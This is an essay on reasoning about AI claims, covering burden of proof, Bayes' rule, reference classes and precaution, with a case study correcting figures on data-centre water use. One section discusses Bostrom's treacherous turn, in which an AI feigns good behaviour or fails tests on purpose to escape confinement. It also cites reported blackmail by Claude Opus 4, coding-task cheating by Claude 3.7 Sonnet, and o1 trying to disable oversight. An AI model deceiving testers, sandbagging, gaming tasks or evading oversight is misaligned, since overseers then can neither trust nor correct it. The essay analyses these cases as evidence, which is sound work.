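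The columnist's claim that AI is overhyped depends partly on definitions. By "AI" they might mean chatbots, or every program that learns from data. By "overhyped" they might mean that sellers' claims go beyond the evidence, that the claims are false, or just that people talk about AI too much. We can find out which they mean by asking, not by experiment. Here we will assume they mean that sellers' claims about language models go beyond the evidence.

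They may also be asserting a fact, such as that coding tools save programmers less time than the programmers think. This was true of one group in early 2025. In a METR experiment that Luccioni and LaCroix cite, experienced developers expected AI to make them 24% faster but took 19% longer. Later METR work found a small gain, which METR thought was an underestimate. To settle the claim for December 2026, someone would have to run a similar experiment with this year's tools, randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without them. A columnist who quotes the 19% as though it described today's tools is using evidence from early 2025 to make a claim about the present.

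The columnist may be forecasting that AI companies will never earn back what they are spending. Nobody can check "never", so the claim needs a date and an amount. For example, it could be that by the end of 2030 the largest companies' total revenue from AI will still be less than their total spending on data centres. Readers could then check that forecast against the companies' accounts.

A causal claim might be that employers are cutting jobs because they believe the hype, not because the software can do the work. Luccioni and LaCroix report that American employers cited AI as the reason for more than 100,000 job cuts in 2026. That is weak evidence either way, since a firm that hired too many people might prefer to blame AI. It would be better to find out whether each firm had a system doing the work before the cuts, whether it quietly rehired afterwards, and how it did compared with similar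 firms that kept their staff. Luccioni and LaCroix also mention a study in which 56% of companies that announced staff reductions saw their shares fall over the following months. That is some evidence of whether investors were pleased, but it doesn't show whether the software worked.

Finally, the columnist may think that the money would do more good in hospitals, or that exaggerating to raise money is wrong even when the exaggeration later comes true. These are value judgements. Two people could agree on every figure in the accounts and still disagree about the hospitals. A vote or a budget negotiation is more likely than a study to settle that disagreement.

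An advocate who answers the columnist by citing the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not refute any of these five claims. The proof would refute a sixth claim, that language models can only repeat what they have read, and the advocate might reasonably ask whether the columnist believes that too.

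## Deciding who has to prove what

Two people can agree on which claim they are discussing and still disagree about who has to prove it. The advocate wants the columnist to say what will stop language models from transforming the economy, and the columnist wants the advocate to show that the models will transform it. Each assumes their own view stands until someone refutes it. Both can cite the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.

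### From Hume to Sagan

The idea goes back to the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who asked in a 1748 essay how to respond to someone who reports seeing a dead man return to life. Either the witness is lying or mistaken, or the man really came back. Hume advised rejecting whichever would be the greater miracle. "A wise man proportions his belief to the evidence", he wrote. The newsletter essay *Do extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence?* traces the idea through the French astronomer Laplace, who held that the stranger a fact is, the stronger the support it needs, to Marcello Truzzi, who wrote in 1978 that an extraordinary claim requires "extraordinary proof". The astronomer Carl Sagan made the maxim famous a year later.

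Sagan never explained what counts as extraordinary. In the philosophy paper *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, Deming (2016) complains that people exploit this gap to discredit research into anomalies, and that some have used the maxim to raise doubts about well-supported mainstream hypotheses. Hume had meant something narrower, a claim that a mass of existing observations directly contradicts, such as a dead man coming back to life. Deming therefore denies that a claim is extraordinary just because it is new or because most people reject it. He adds that extraordinary evidence is only a very large number of ordinary observations.

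In arguments about AI, the maxim is most often used to answer people who warn of catastrophe. *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence* applies it to the claim that AI will probably kill everyone, for which the essay finds "a dearth of evidence". By Hume's standard that claim is not extraordinary, since nobody has ever observed a superintelligent machine, harmless or otherwise. But by the same standard, neither is the claim that a particular new start-up will be the next Google. No mass of observations contradicts it, yet a sensible investor still begins by doubting it. The investor starts from a low probability, and there is an exact rule for how evidence should change that probability.

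### Bayes' rule

The rule carries the name of Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English minister. A person's *prior* is the probability they give a claim before considering the evidence at hand. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99. With those definitions the rule is a single multiplication:

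posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 10,000 companies each claim that their AI system halves the errors in customers' accounts, and that 1% of them are right. Then 100 claims are true and 9,900 are false. Suppose also that a favourable customer trial turns up for half of the true claims and a tenth of the false ones, perhaps because some trials are sloppy. The likelihood ratio is then 5. Among the companies with a favourable trial, 50 are right and 990 are wrong, so a favourable trial raises the probability that a company's claim is true from 1% to about 5%.

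Now an outside auditor checks the accounts, with the same likelihood ratio. Of the companies that pass both tests, 25 are right and 99 are wrong, so about 20% are right. If a university then runs a third study with the same ratio, an average of 12.5 right and 9.9 wrong companies pass all three. The claim then has about a 56% chance of being true. In odds, that is 1 to 99 multiplied by 5 three times, or 125 to 99.

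The multiplication only works if the findings are independent. If the auditor and the university had only repeated the customer trial's conclusion, there would be one finding, and the probability would still be about 5%. Critics can make this mistake as easily as salesmen, for example by counting three columns that quote the same early-2025 experiment, in which programmers took 19% longer with AI, as three findings. Most real findings are partly independent, as when three laboratories use the same flawed benchmark, so the probability lies somewhere between 5% and 56%.

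Put this way, the maxim loses most of its mystery. An extraordinary claim is one with a very low prior, and extraordinary evidence has a very high likelihood ratio. A claim that starts at 1% needs evidence 99 times likelier if it is true than if it is false, just to become an even bet. The starting point matters a great deal even when people agree about everything else:

| Prior | After three independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 5 |
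|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 56% |
| 10% | 93% |
| 50% | 99% |

People in the top and bottom rows could read the same three studies, agree on how good they were, and still call each other irrational. Much of the dispute over AI's future is like this, because both sides have usually heard of the same proofs and benchmarks.

People arguing about AI can also disagree about likelihood ratios, which depend on the claim being tested. The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis has an enormous ratio for the claim that AI can beat the best mathematicians to a result. Its ratio is much smaller for the claim that AI will transform the economy within a few years, because Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject that claim, also expect capabilities to keep advancing quickly.

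### How extraordinary is transformative AI?

Williams argues for starting with a low probability. The people he doubts expect recursive self-improvement to produce superintelligence within a few years, and superintelligence to change the world almost at once, perhaps by fitting a century of technological progress into a decade. That would be the largest and fastest transformation in human history. "Crazy things rarely happen", Williams writes, so the burden of proof falls on whoever predicts one. He grants that the forecasting record on capabilities seems to favour the people he doubts. He also thinks the best sceptical arguments show only that these people are wrong about speed and scale, not about the direction in which AI is heading.

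The most careful reply to this kind of argument was written five years earlier. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky said he had the same first reaction and explained why he abandoned it. He was then co-head of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that produced most of the analyses he relied on. By transformative AI he meant AI powerful enough to bring about "a new, qualitatively different future". He put the chance of it at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

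Karnofsky suggests that when people call a claim too wild to believe, they usually have some simple way of looking at it that makes it improbable. For example, a start-up is unlikely to become the next Google because there are many start-ups and very few companies like Google. He therefore looked for simple views that might make transformative AI improbable and worked out what each implies.

One objection to Karnofsky's claim that ours has a 15 to 30% chance of being the most important century is based on the number of centuries. Humans have existed for somewhere between 500 and 50,000 centuries, and if their future is as long as their past, a century picked at random has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. Karnofsky answers that this century isn't a random pick, because the world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all of earlier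 history, and serious work on AI began within living memory. Still, he estimates that even a version of the calculation generous to him leaves a factor of about 100 to make up, and he accepts that as a burden of proof.

Another view is that people have tried and failed to build thinking machines for decades, so there is little reason to expect them to succeed now. One of the Open Philanthropy reports addresses this argument by extending an old puzzle about the sunrise. If the sun has risen on each of *N* days and you know nothing else about the universe, a standard formula puts the chance that it rises tomorrow at (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). By 2021, researchers had failed to build human-level AI for 65 years, counting from the 1956 workshop that named the field. Extended to cover another 15 years, the crude formula gives a 66/81 chance of continued failure, which leaves about an 18.5% chance of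 success by 2036. The report's more careful versions give between 1% and 18% by 2036, with a best guess of 8%. Its best guesses for 2060 and 2100 are 13% and 20%.

Those are forecasts by someone who knows nothing about AI except how long people have tried and how much they have spent. The detailed evidence about AI needs a combined likelihood ratio of about 7 to get from the report's 13% for 2060 to Karnofsky's 50%, and 8 to get from 20% to two thirds by 2100. In the accounting example, two independent findings would have been more than enough. In an email printed in Marginal Revolution's *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), Karnofsky summed up this kind of analysis as rebutting the idea of "a giant burden of proof".

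Karnofsky is less comfortable with the economic version of the objection. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, and transformative AI would raise annual growth to perhaps 100% or more. He replies that growth has mostly accelerated over thousands of years, and that one projection of this longer trend has it exploding some time between 2043 and 2065. But he warns against relying on a model that cannot fully account for the industrial revolution, and the recent steadiness makes him sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier. In response to the complaint that people have repeatedly overhyped AI, he finds one period, from 1956 to 1973, when experts' expectations of human-level machines were probably too high. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about useful products for narrow purposes.

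Karnofsky and Williams therefore disagree less than their slogans make it seem. Karnofsky defended a forecast over several decades, and Williams doubts one over a few years. A person can think, without contradiction, that AI will probably transform the world by 2060 but probably not by 2029. The low prior matters most for the date, as does evidence about speed, such as METR's finding that AI is probably helping to build better AI. Karnofsky also offers a good test for default scepticism. Some people will live through an exceptional century, so a habit of reasoning that would reliably convince them otherwise must be flawed.

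Others deny that there is any burden of proof to meet. *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence*, a LessWrong post by blake8086 (2023), derives the danger of AI from five "axioms": AI only ever gets better, intelligence always helps, nobody knows how to give a machine human values, resources are finite, and nobody can stop an AI that is smarter than people. It concludes that AI risk is the ordinary claim and that safe AI is the extreme one.

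The commenters were not convinced. Jiro pointed out that everyone thinks their own beliefs follow naturally from the evidence, so by this test nobody would ever consider their own claims extraordinary. Odd anon thinks there are good ways to show that AI risk is not an extraordinary claim, but found the axioms "pretty suspect" because, for instance, AI could keep improving without soon surpassing people. TAG noted that a company can only sell an AI that does roughly what its users want, so ordinary commercial development already involves some alignment.

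Anyone who thinks each of the five axioms is 80% likely, and independent of the others, should give all five together a probability of about 33%. That is too low to make disaster the default expectation, but far too high to ignore. blake8086 makes a stronger point, which is that optimists tend to picture one disaster, usually from a film, and judge it improbable. Many improbable disasters can add up to a probable one, but many improbable ways of muddling through can add up in the same way.

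### Choosing what to compare AI with

When nothing quite like this has happened before, people usually get their prior from a reference class, a set of past cases they think similar enough to count. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander shows how easily this goes wrong. If AI is compared to major inventions, there have been perhaps a hundred since agriculture and none has killed everyone, so the base rate is about 0%. If it is compared to the dozen or so times a species of early human gave rise to a more intelligent one, by his account the successor wiped out its predecessor every time, so the base rate is about 100%. People on LessWrong call arguing over which comparison to use "reference class tennis".

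The sunrise formula makes both estimates less extreme. After a hundred harmless inventions in a row, the chance that the next one is fatal is about 1%, and after twelve replacements out of twelve, the chance of another is about 93%. The same arithmetic still gives very different answers depending on which class is used. Neither class is a very good comparison for AI. Ploughs and printing presses did not make plans. Early humans did not design their successors, test them, or decide whether to release them, and anthropologists disagree about whether each species exterminated the last.

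Sceptics often compare warnings about AI with earlier predictions of the end of the world. *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now* (Robbins, 2026) goes back to England in 1014, when Viking armies had driven out the king and the Archbishop of York wrongly preached that the world "is nearing the end". But nobody can look back on a correct prediction of human extinction, so the record would consist entirely of failures however great the danger had been. The record does show that a warning is weak evidence by itself. People announce the end of the world in safe times and in dangerous ones, so the announcement alone has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The same is true of a founder's announcement of a revolution, so both kinds of claim have to be judged on the reasons given for them.

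Williams gives the trends preferred by people who expect superintelligence soon, such as METR's measurements of the length of software tasks the best models can complete. But even with METR's measurements alone, the forecast depends heavily on the period used to calculate the trend. Suppose a model can now finish a task that takes one working day. If the length doubles every seven months, the average pace since 2019, its successors will handle tasks of about 35 working days in three years. If it doubles every four months, which is nearer the recent pace, they will handle tasks of 512 working days, or about two years of full-time work.

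Alexander cites a LessWrong saying that the only winning move at reference class tennis is not to play, and he thinks that using base rates is no easier than any other way of reasoning about AI. That seems a little too pessimistic. A reference class is useful if its members share whatever would cause the outcome, and people can argue about whether they do. Inventions without aims are a poor guide to whether a machine will pursue its own, but electricity and the internet are a fairly good guide to how quickly businesses will adopt a new tool. Someone who tries several classes and reports the range of results is also harder to fool than someone who stops at the first class that suits them.

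People who have put a number on the risk from AI can check whether it fits how they expect their opinion to change. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that anyone who puts AI doom at 1% should think it less than 10% likely that they will ever put it at 10%. If they thought it more likely than that, the average of their possible future estimates would be above 1%, and they ought to raise their estimate today. A sceptic who says 1% while half expecting to be worried in a couple of years does not really believe 1%. Likewise, someone who is 99% sure of catastrophe should think there is at most a 2% chance that they will ever come down to 50%.

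### Putting the whole burden on the rival claim

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about the risks of AI, coined the term "vulgopopperians" for people who always conclude that the burden of proof is on the other side. The name refers to the philosopher of science Karl Popper, who emphasized that a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, while no number of white swans can prove it. Vulgopopperians apply this asymmetry to disputes where it does not belong.

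Häggström's example concerns two hypotheses, that people could build superintelligence by 2100 and that they could not. Two computer scientists in Gothenburg who had criticised his book treated the pessimistic hypothesis as true until somebody built superintelligence, and dismissed any weaker evidence as showing only that it was logically possible. Häggström replied that an opponent could just as well treat superintelligence as achievable until somebody proved that there was an obstacle no engineer could get round. He defends neither approach, and thinks a fair enquirer starts by treating the two hypotheses alike. Advocates do shift the burden of proof to sceptics when they ask them to name the exact obstacle that will stop progress, and treat the lack of an answer as proof that there isn't one.

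The two critics have a reasonable defence. One of them asked Häggström whether people must calculate the probability of every crazy scenario before they may call something else more pressing. When the particle collider at CERN opened, some people feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth, and hardly anyone thinks the physicists should have stopped. Nobody has time to examine everything, and it is fine to start with a low prior if you can give reasons for it. But physicists had published detailed arguments for why the danger from the collider was tiny. Häggström complains that nobody has done the same for AI, and that his critics offered a hunch instead. It is fair to answer a claim about AI by explaining why you think it is unlikely, but objecting that it hasn't been proved is fair only if the person making it said it had been.

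### Treating uncertainty as safety

The economist Tyler Cowen recommends a different response to warnings of catastrophe, which he calls "radical agnosticism". In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he argues that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI, just as nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era knew what would follow. On this view, every specific scenario is unlikely, including extinction. He suspects that people who keep arguing about the distant future talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is much easier to describe than a world that keeps working. He concludes that "we should take the plunge" with AI.

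Alexander calls this the *safe uncertainty fallacy*, the argument that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. It might carry missionaries, scientists, or traders who want to buy uranium. Someone who listed a hundred possibilities could put the chance that the aliens kill everyone at 1%, and could halve it by listing a hundred more, but the length of the list has no bearing on what the aliens will do. Alexander also recalls that early in the coronavirus pandemic, doctors who found no study of whether the virus spread between people reassured the public that there was no evidence it did, though there was also no evidence that it didn't.

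Alexander's own rule for total ignorance is to assign 50%. This has the same defect as the hundred scenarios, because the answer depends on how you divide the possibilities. Someone who knows nothing about the color of a ball in a box might give red a 50% chance if the options are "red" and "not red", but 33% if they are "red", "green" and "blue". But Alexander is right that a person who gives any low number is no longer agnostic and needs to give a reason. He estimates a 33% chance that AI causes human extinction, and complains that "distant possibility" could mean anything from 33% to 1%.

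Marginal Revolution contains a better argument than the one Alexander attacks. Cowen thinks that the decades of American dominance and slow technological change in which most of his readers grew up are ending anyway, so "there is no 'ongoing stasis' option on the table". He argues that refusing AI would mean facing other upheavals without its help, quite possibly with China in the lead. This rightly counts the risks of refusing AI as well as the risks of developing it. But Cowen is no longer agnostic about the consequences of a radical technology when he expects the good to outweigh the bad considerably and international cooperation to fail. Those forecasts need the same sort of support as the pessimists' forecasts. Even if the quiet decades are over, people can still influence how fast things change.

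Uncertainty does not favour the pessimist by default either. A reader of Astral Codex Ten called the exchange "null hypothesis football", in which one side assumes the risk is zero until proven otherwise and the other assumes AI is dangerous until proven safe.

### When good behaviour proves nothing

Some arguments seem to leave no way for evidence to count against them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considered the obvious safety measure of keeping a powerful AI in a closed test environment and releasing it only after it has behaved well many times. He objected that a sufficiently clever AI with hostile aims would behave well during the tests in order to get out. He called the hostile behavior that would follow its release the *treacherous turn*.

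Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares Bostrom's argument with one in the philosophy of religion. Atheists argue that a good and all-powerful God would not permit pointless suffering, such as that of a deer dying unseen in a forest fire. Sceptical theists reply that such suffering may look pointless only because humans cannot grasp God's reasons. Bostrom likewise denies that we can infer what an AI is really like from how it looks.

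The move causes problems in both cases. A sceptical theist who finds a bleeding child tied to a tree ought to wonder whether a rescue would spoil some greater good. Bostrom also allows that an AI might hide its abilities by failing tests on purpose, and Danaher remarks that IBM's quiz-playing program Watson might then already be doing so. He sees two ways to respond. People can call this absurd and revise the treacherous turn so that careful testing counts as some evidence of safety. Or they can take it seriously, in which case they should be far more worried than Bostrom and shut down AI research now. Danaher, who writes as a sympathiser, doesn't choose between them. He thinks that people on all sides need to say how much weight a merely possible scenario deserves.

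*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, say the book's theory makes no testable predictions about today's systems and is therefore "functionally unfalsifiable". If a colleague brings homemade cookies to the office, they could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

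Yudkowsky and Soares answer, in a passage Barnett and colleagues quote, that companies train a chatbot over and over until it says friendly things, so its saying them is "not very much evidence about its internal state". This is correct under Bayes' rule, because if a system would talk in a friendly way whatever its aims, friendly talk has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The cookies are different because people have long experience of colleagues and their baking, which gives poisoning a tiny prior probability, while nobody has comparable experience of superintelligent machines.

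But the rule also limits what Yudkowsky and Soares can say. Suppose a round of tests would catch a dangerous system misbehaving 20% of the time and a safe one 1% of the time. Someone who starts out 50% confident that a system is dangerous should go up to about 95% if the tests catch it misbehaving and down to about 45% if they don't. The drop is small because the tests miss most dangerous systems, but it cannot be zero, because if bad behaviour counts as evidence of danger, its absence has to count as evidence of safety. Repeated clean results from better and more varied tests should keep lowering the estimate. Yudkowsky and Soares do cite bad behaviour, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail and Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks. So their theory is not quite as untestable as Barnett and colleagues claim, and they should lower their own estimate of the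 danger after every clean test.

Barnett and colleagues reply that everything on the list is rare, and that it is human behaviour, whereas the theory predicts alien motives. This is odd reassurance, since blackmail by a machine is still blackmail even if its motives are human. Their argument about whether engineers can learn from mistakes is better. Yudkowsky and Soares think there is one critical try, because an AI strong enough to kill everyone leaves no chance to correct the error. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI systems, like Microsoft today, are hard to control but cannot take over the world, so people can find and fix the faults.

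A treacherous turn would come without warning only if no AI on the way to superintelligence ever deceived people clumsily. In 2024, outside testers caught OpenAI's o1 trying to disable its oversight, which is worrying evidence about the systems but fairly encouraging evidence that the tests work. Advocates of AI can make their own position untestable too, by claiming that a later version will fix every failure of today's models without saying which version.

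### Believing and acting

People buy fire insurance without expecting their house to burn down. A company or government can likewise have good reason to guard against a harm it thinks is unlikely. Whether it should depends on how the probability of the harm compares with the price of preventing it.

Suppose a company could release a new model today or test it for three months first, which would cost $50 million in lost sales. The company thinks there is a 2% chance that the model has a flaw that would let criminals do $10 billion of damage, and the tests would find such a flaw half the time. Testing would prevent an expected 0.02 × 0.5 × $10 billion, or $100 million, of damage. That is twice what testing would cost, so the company should test, even though it is 98% sure that the model has no such flaw.

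Suppose that hospitals would use the model to catch dangerous prescriptions, and that a three-month delay would cost patients the equivalent of $80 million. The delay would then cost $130 million in all, and the company should release the model. The chance of a flaw now has to be above 2.6% for testing to be worthwhile, up from 1% with the first set of costs. Two directors could agree on every fact about the model and vote differently because only one of them had counted the cost of the delay to patients. The decision depends only on whether the chance of a flaw is above the threshold, so it would be wrong to demand proof that the model is dangerous or proof that it's safe.

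This is why Williams, though sceptical, says that the chance of being wrong should weigh heavily in collective decisions. Someone who has made no claim has nothing to prove in an argument about what to believe, but may still have to justify refusing to take precautions.

Multiplying a loss by its probability becomes unreliable when the possible loss is human extinction, because if a loss is large enough, almost any probability will justify almost any sacrifice. *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, compares scenarios of extinction with scenarios of growth, and the newsletter Faster, Please! summed up its reading of the paper as "Shut it down. Move on." Another reader of Astral Codex Ten illustrated the problem by suggesting that alien warships might be coming to demolish the Earth and that rapid development of AI might be the only hope of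 survival, a scenario that there is no evidence against either. Danaher's answer is to set a floor, so that an infinitesimal risk of extinction deserves no attention but a risk of 5 or 10% may well do. Any floor is somewhat arbitrary, but most people who warn about AI aren't relying on tiny probabilities. Alexander reports a survey suggesting that the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10%, and someone who wants to dismiss the warnings has to argue that those figures are much too high.

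Many laws rely on the *precautionary principle* instead of the arithmetic. In its mild form, this holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to prevent serious or irreversible harm. In its strong form, it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to do the risky thing. Drug regulators, for example, require a manufacturer to show that a medicine is safe and works before selling it. Huang asks for something close to the strong form when he says companies should not release a product they cannot show to be safe, although he would leave them to enforce this themselves.

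Advocates of fast development usually reject the precautionary principle. The Abundance Institute's *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, an advocacy paper, draws on a 2013 article by Adam Thierer that warns against applying the principle to information technology, though it accepts that algorithms can pose real threats and that many critics are levelheaded. The main objection, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made well known, is that the strong form of the principle contradicts itself. Stopping a technology can also cause serious harm, and nobody can prove that it won't. A ban on medical AI might lead to the deaths of patients whom the AI would have diagnosed in time, and a pause in one country might let a less careful one take the lead. Applied consistently, the principle would forbid both the technology and the ban. People who use it tend not to notice this because they only consider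 the risks of the technology.

Society can reasonably put the burden of proof on whoever knows most about a risk and can most easily investigate it. For an unreleased model, that is the company that built it. Society can also ask for more evidence before an irreversible step than before one that a later government could reverse. A laboratory that wants to release a model's weights, which nobody can recall once people have copied them, should have to provide more evidence than one that offers access through a website it can switch off. A critic who wants a one-year halt to data centre construction needs less evidence than one who wants a permanent ban. An advocate who wants the public to guarantee thirty years of electricity for those data centres needs a good deal more than a forecast of demand.

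## Checking a number: the case of AI and water

Residents who campaign against data centres often start with the water used for cooling. Two figures have spread especially widely. One was that a planned data centre in Chile could use a thousand times as much water as the people living around it, and the other is that ChatGPT uses a bottle of water to write an email. A reader could have found the error in the first figure with a minute's arithmetic, and the researcher behind the second says people should no longer use it.

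### The data centre in Cerrillos

In 2025 Karen Hao, a former senior AI editor at *MIT Technology Review*, published *Empire of AI*, a critical book about OpenAI. One chapter follows activists in Cerrillos, on the edge of Santiago, opposing a data centre that Google wanted to build there. Hao wrote that it could use more than a thousand times the water that the municipality's roughly 88,000 residents consumed in a year. Some six months later Andy Masley, who then ran an effective altruism organisation in Washington, D.C., and described himself to WIRED as "just some guy", argued in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* (2025) that the figure could not be right.

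Hao had divided the data centre's potential water use by the residents' consumption. Google's environmental report said the data centre could use 169 litres of water a second, which is about 5.33 billion litres a year. For the residents, Hao used a document from the municipal water service, which gave their consumption in 2019 as 5,097,946 litres. The first number is 1,045 times the second.

Masley divided the residents' figure by the number of residents and got less than a glass of water each per day for drinking, cooking, washing and flushing the toilet. He noted that an adult needs two to four litres a day just to stay alive, and that the average Chilean buys about 180. He correctly suspected that the water service had measured in cubic metres, which hold 1,000 litres each. Hao (2025) traced the mistake to the document, which gave the unit as litres instead of cubic metres, and published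 a correction thanking Masley and setting out the arithmetic.

| | As first published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Residents' use in 2019 | 5.10 million litres | 5.10 billion litres |
| Use per resident per day | 0.16 litres | 159 litres |
| Data centre's maximum, as a multiple of residents' use | 1,045 | 1.045 |

Hao had doubted the number before the book came out. In a comment under Masley's post, she wrote that a Chilean colleague had asked the water service whether it had mixed up its units. The service never replied, so they asked journalists and organisations that had followed the story, and these sources backed the figure. If they had relied on the same document or on each other, their agreement added no new evidence. Dividing the figure by 88,000 would have been quicker and more reliable. A report in the Oman Observer compared the planned water use with the annual consumption of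 the suburb's 80,000 inhabitants, which is about the right scale.

### Maximum use and expected use

Masley thinks even 1.045 is much too high, and puts the ratio at about 0.22, because 169 litres a second was the most the data centre could draw, with every server running on the hottest day. Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, were allowed to draw the same maximum, and used 275 million gallons in a year, about 20% of it. So Masley expected the Chilean data centre to use about a million gallons a day. He calculated that this would be 3% of the supply of the whole municipal system, which serves about 650,000 people. Three percent of those people is 19,500, or 0.22 times the population of Cerrillos.

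Masley also made a mistake. A million gallons (about 3.8 million litres) a day is 1.39 billion litres a year, but he wrote 1.767 billion. Correcting that lowers his ratio to about 0.19. Taking 20% of Hao's corrected ratio gives 0.21, so the mistake makes little difference.

Hao declined to apply a discount. She argued that any choice would be speculation, because researchers do not agree on what discount to use for an unbuilt data centre, and that "could use" is accurate. She added that companies can ask for more water later. Amazon, for example, asked the government of Aragon, in Spain, to raise the limit for its three existing data centres there by 48%, citing heat waves.

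Hao and Masley both have a point. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a data centre's water use on its busiest day is often six times its daily average, and sometimes more than ten times. It is therefore quite normal for a centre to average a fifth of its maximum, and very unlikely that it would use its maximum all year. For the yearly total, Masley's discount is more realistic than Hao's figure. But the maximum matters to a water engineer, who has to plan for the hottest day.

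The activists were most worried about the aquifer, and neither ratio measures the danger to it. According to Climate Case Chart's *Municipality of Cerrillos Google data center v Evaluation Commission*, the water was to come from three wells in the Santiago Central Aquifer, where Google held water rights. A judge quoted by Mediabanco also described the 169 litres a second as water from the aquifer. Judging the danger would require knowing how much water the aquifer could spare during a drought that was already in its ninth year in 2019, and comparing the data centre with residents' taps does not show that. In 2022 Google proposed cooling the building with air instead. Google halted the project after a court told it to reconsider the effects of climate change on the aquifer.

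### Withdrawal and consumption

Hao also corrected the verb in the book's claim that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year worldwide by 2027. The figure came from a paper by Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, and his colleagues, but it was their projection for *withdrawal*, which is all the water that people take from a river, lake or aquifer. *Consumption* is the part that does not return, usually because it evaporates. The paper's projection for consumption was 100 to 158 billion gallons, about a tenth as much.

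The two are far apart because most of the withdrawal happens at power plants, which take in large amounts of water for cooling and return most of it. The returned water often has a different quality, according to Cooley and Shimabuku's *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (2026), so Masley is too generous in calling it "unaffected". Han and colleagues estimate that data centres themselves evaporate about 75% of the water they withdraw, compared with about 12% for other users of public water systems. A gallon withdrawn at a power plant therefore depletes a river less than a gallon withdrawn at a data centre.

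The same confusion returned in August 2026, when Ceres, a sustainable investment group, estimated that power plants used 3.4 trillion gallons of water, or 10.4 million acre-feet, to supply data centres in seven American states in 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Data centers use more water than California cities, study says* (2026) compared this with the 8 million acre-feet that California's cities need in a year. *American data centers in just seven states are reportedly using more water* (Amir, 2026) said in its summary line that data centres "consume" the 10.4 million acre-feet.

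But these were withdrawals, as Trellis' *The hidden water liability of AI data centers* makes clear, and California's total was the largest because it relied most on hydropower. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, estimated that power plants *consumed* 211 billion gallons to supply all American data centres in 2023, about a sixteenth as much. Cities also return much of the water they withdraw, so Bloomberg Law's comparison is defensible, but its word "consume" is wrong. The Ceres figure is also rough, because only 194 of more than 1,400 power plants had reported their water use, according to Latitude Media's *Data centers' hidden water footprint is linked to the grid*. Ceres estimated the rest from standard figures for each type of plant.

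The Berkeley report estimated that data centres consumed 17.4 billion gallons of water on their own sites in 2023, a twelfth of what the power plants supplying them consumed. People disagree about whether to add the two. Jonathan Koomey, who co-wrote the report, told WIRED that he is increasingly convinced the power plants' water should be left out, because people seldom count it for other industries. But that leaves most of the water uncounted, and a company that switches from water to air cooling can reduce its own use while increasing the power plant's. Either method is reasonable if both sides of a comparison use it, but comparing a data centre's water, power plants included, with the water from a golf course's sprinklers mixes the two.

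### The bottle of water

In The Markup's *The Secret Water Footprint of AI Technology* (2023), Ren estimated that ChatGPT needed a half-litre bottle of water for 20 to 50 questions and answers. His group's method was a short formula:

water per prompt = energy per prompt × (on-site water per unit of energy + power-plant water per unit of energy)

The group assumed that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, used about 4 watt-hours (Wh) per prompt. On average in the US, each kilowatt-hour used roughly 0.55 litres of water at the data centre and 3.14 litres at the power plant. That makes about 15 millilitres per prompt, or 34 prompts per half-litre bottle.

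In September 2024 the *Washington Post*, working with Ren, reported that GPT-4 used a whole bottle of water for one 100-word email. The estimate used the same formula with a higher energy figure, 140 Wh, and 0.14 kWh times 3.69 litres per kWh is 0.52 litres. Checking the water claim therefore meant checking the 140 Wh. Masley points out in *I might have found the specific way* that GPT-4 ran on servers that drew about 10 kilowatts. At that power, one email would have taken up a whole server for 50 seconds, although each server handles many prompts at once and answers them in a few seconds.

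Masley also tried to work out where the 140 Wh came from. On a podcast, Ren had described scaling up from smaller models and mentioned one with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion, about 26 times as many, but the same reports suggested that it used only about 280 billion at a time, four times as many as the smaller model. The smaller model's energy figure came from research machines, and *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) finds that such measurements can be 4 to 20 times too high because they leave out methods that companies use to save energy. Masley concluded that the estimate of a bottle of water was 50 to 250 times too high.

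Ren explains the figure differently. In Sentient's *Everyone's Talking About ChatGPT's Water Use*, he says the energy estimate came from EcoLogits, an organisation that tracks the energy use of AI services, as of mid-2024. Masley's reconstruction is plausible, but it should not be repeated as the known cause.

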